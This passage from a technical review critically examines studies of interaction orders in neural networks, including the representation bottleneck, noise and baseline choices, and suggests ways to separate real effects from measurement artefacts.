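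They first described the bottleneck in 2021 for convolutional and simple fully connected networks. The December 2025 version adds vision transformers, language models such as BERT, and networks for 3D shapes. The U shape appeared within the first ten passes through the training data and persisted.

This doesn't contradict the results on set size. Take ten variables, and suppose that every pair has a Harsanyi interaction of 2, every set of three has −0.5, and all larger sets have none. A pair's mean joint effect in contexts of size $m$ is then

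$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = 2 - 0.5m.$$

The interaction between two variables is 2 with no other variables present, 0 with four and −2 with all eight. Its absolute value is therefore U-shaped in the number of other variables present, although no interaction involves more than three variables. Total strength also declines with set size, from 90 for the 45 pairs to 60 for the 120 sets of three.

Random outputs would also give a U shape. With ten variables and independent errors of standard deviation $s$, a pair's joint effect in one context has a standard deviation of $2s$. There is one context of size 0 and one of size 8, but 70 of size 4, and averaging over those 70 reduces the standard deviation to $0.24s$. Noise therefore makes middle-sized contexts look weak, because errors cancel in the average. It also makes middle-order sets look strong, because researchers add up the absolute sizes of their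 interactions.

Deng and colleagues explain the bottleneck by a similar cancellation during training. They assume that the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, average to zero across contexts. The learning strength for contexts of size $m$ is then proportional to

$$\frac{n-m-1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}}.$$

For ten variables, the strength falls from 1 at $m = 0$ to 0.06 at $m = 5$, then rises only to 0.11 at $m = 8$. To match the measured curves, they replace $n$ with a much smaller "effective" number of variables.

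The theory may be right, but the U shape alone is not strong evidence for it, because the cancellation could occur in the measurement. Taking the absolute value in each context before averaging would help separate the two explanations.

Deng and colleagues also changed the interactions deliberately, by adding terms to the training loss that suppress pair effects in large or small contexts. The results for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 were:

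| Training | Training loss | Gap between test and training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Large contexts suppressed | 0.093 | 0.384 |
| Ordinary | 0.004 | 0.580 |
| Small contexts suppressed | 0.004 | 0.761 |

In a five-layer network trained on census data, accuracy under adversarial perturbations was 42.4%, 38.2% and 7.3%, respectively.

An intervention is better evidence than two changes that happen at the same time, but this one concerns context size, not the number of variables in an interaction. The added terms also use the network's outputs on masked inputs, so they train it on partly hidden images, which alone could reduce overfitting. On tabular data, the different versions had similar final test accuracies.

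### Remedies for noise

Ren and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both use the AND-OR search's 2% tolerance on each output as their main remedy. This tolerance can erase even large high-order effects, so a network that seems to have none may still have some. High-order interactions that remain are harder to dismiss as noise, which strengthens the evidence from the second phase of training.

Both groups also discard interactions below the threshold, which is the same for every order. A threshold that grew in proportion to $2^{|S|/2}$ would let through the same share of noise at each order. If it were 0.18 for pairs, it would be 2.88 for a set of ten. Setting it would require an estimate of $s$, which neither paper gives. Researchers could estimate the part of $s$ that comes from rounding by running the network at higher precision and comparing the outputs.

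Averaging over 50 inputs doesn't remove the noise. The studies average absolute values or keep positive and negative effects separate, so errors of opposite sign don't cancel.

### Would another baseline give the same orders?

The four studies used these settings:

| Study | Baseline | Variables | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Zeroed ReLU feature map; [MASK]; centre of each cluster of 3D points | 10 | 3% of the average change in output |
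| Cheng and colleagues | Zeroed ReLU feature map; [MASK] | 10 | 2% of the average change in output |
| Qin and colleagues | One substitute token per model | Words in the question and options, 13 in one example | 0.1 after scaling |
| Deng and colleagues | Typically each variable's mean | Not given in the main text | None |

Ren and colleagues found the two phases with three baselines, but used each for a different kind of data. Neither they nor Cheng and colleagues report measuring the same network with a second baseline. A second baseline could change the result, because it can split one high-order interaction into many lower-order effects.

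For images, an effect that the researchers count as order 2 could also depend on many of the 54 patches they never mask.

Measuring fifty inputs takes about half an hour, so a researcher could repeat the measurement with a second baseline at several stages of training in a single day. If the high-order interactions still appeared when the loss gap opened, the original baseline would be much less likely to have caused them.
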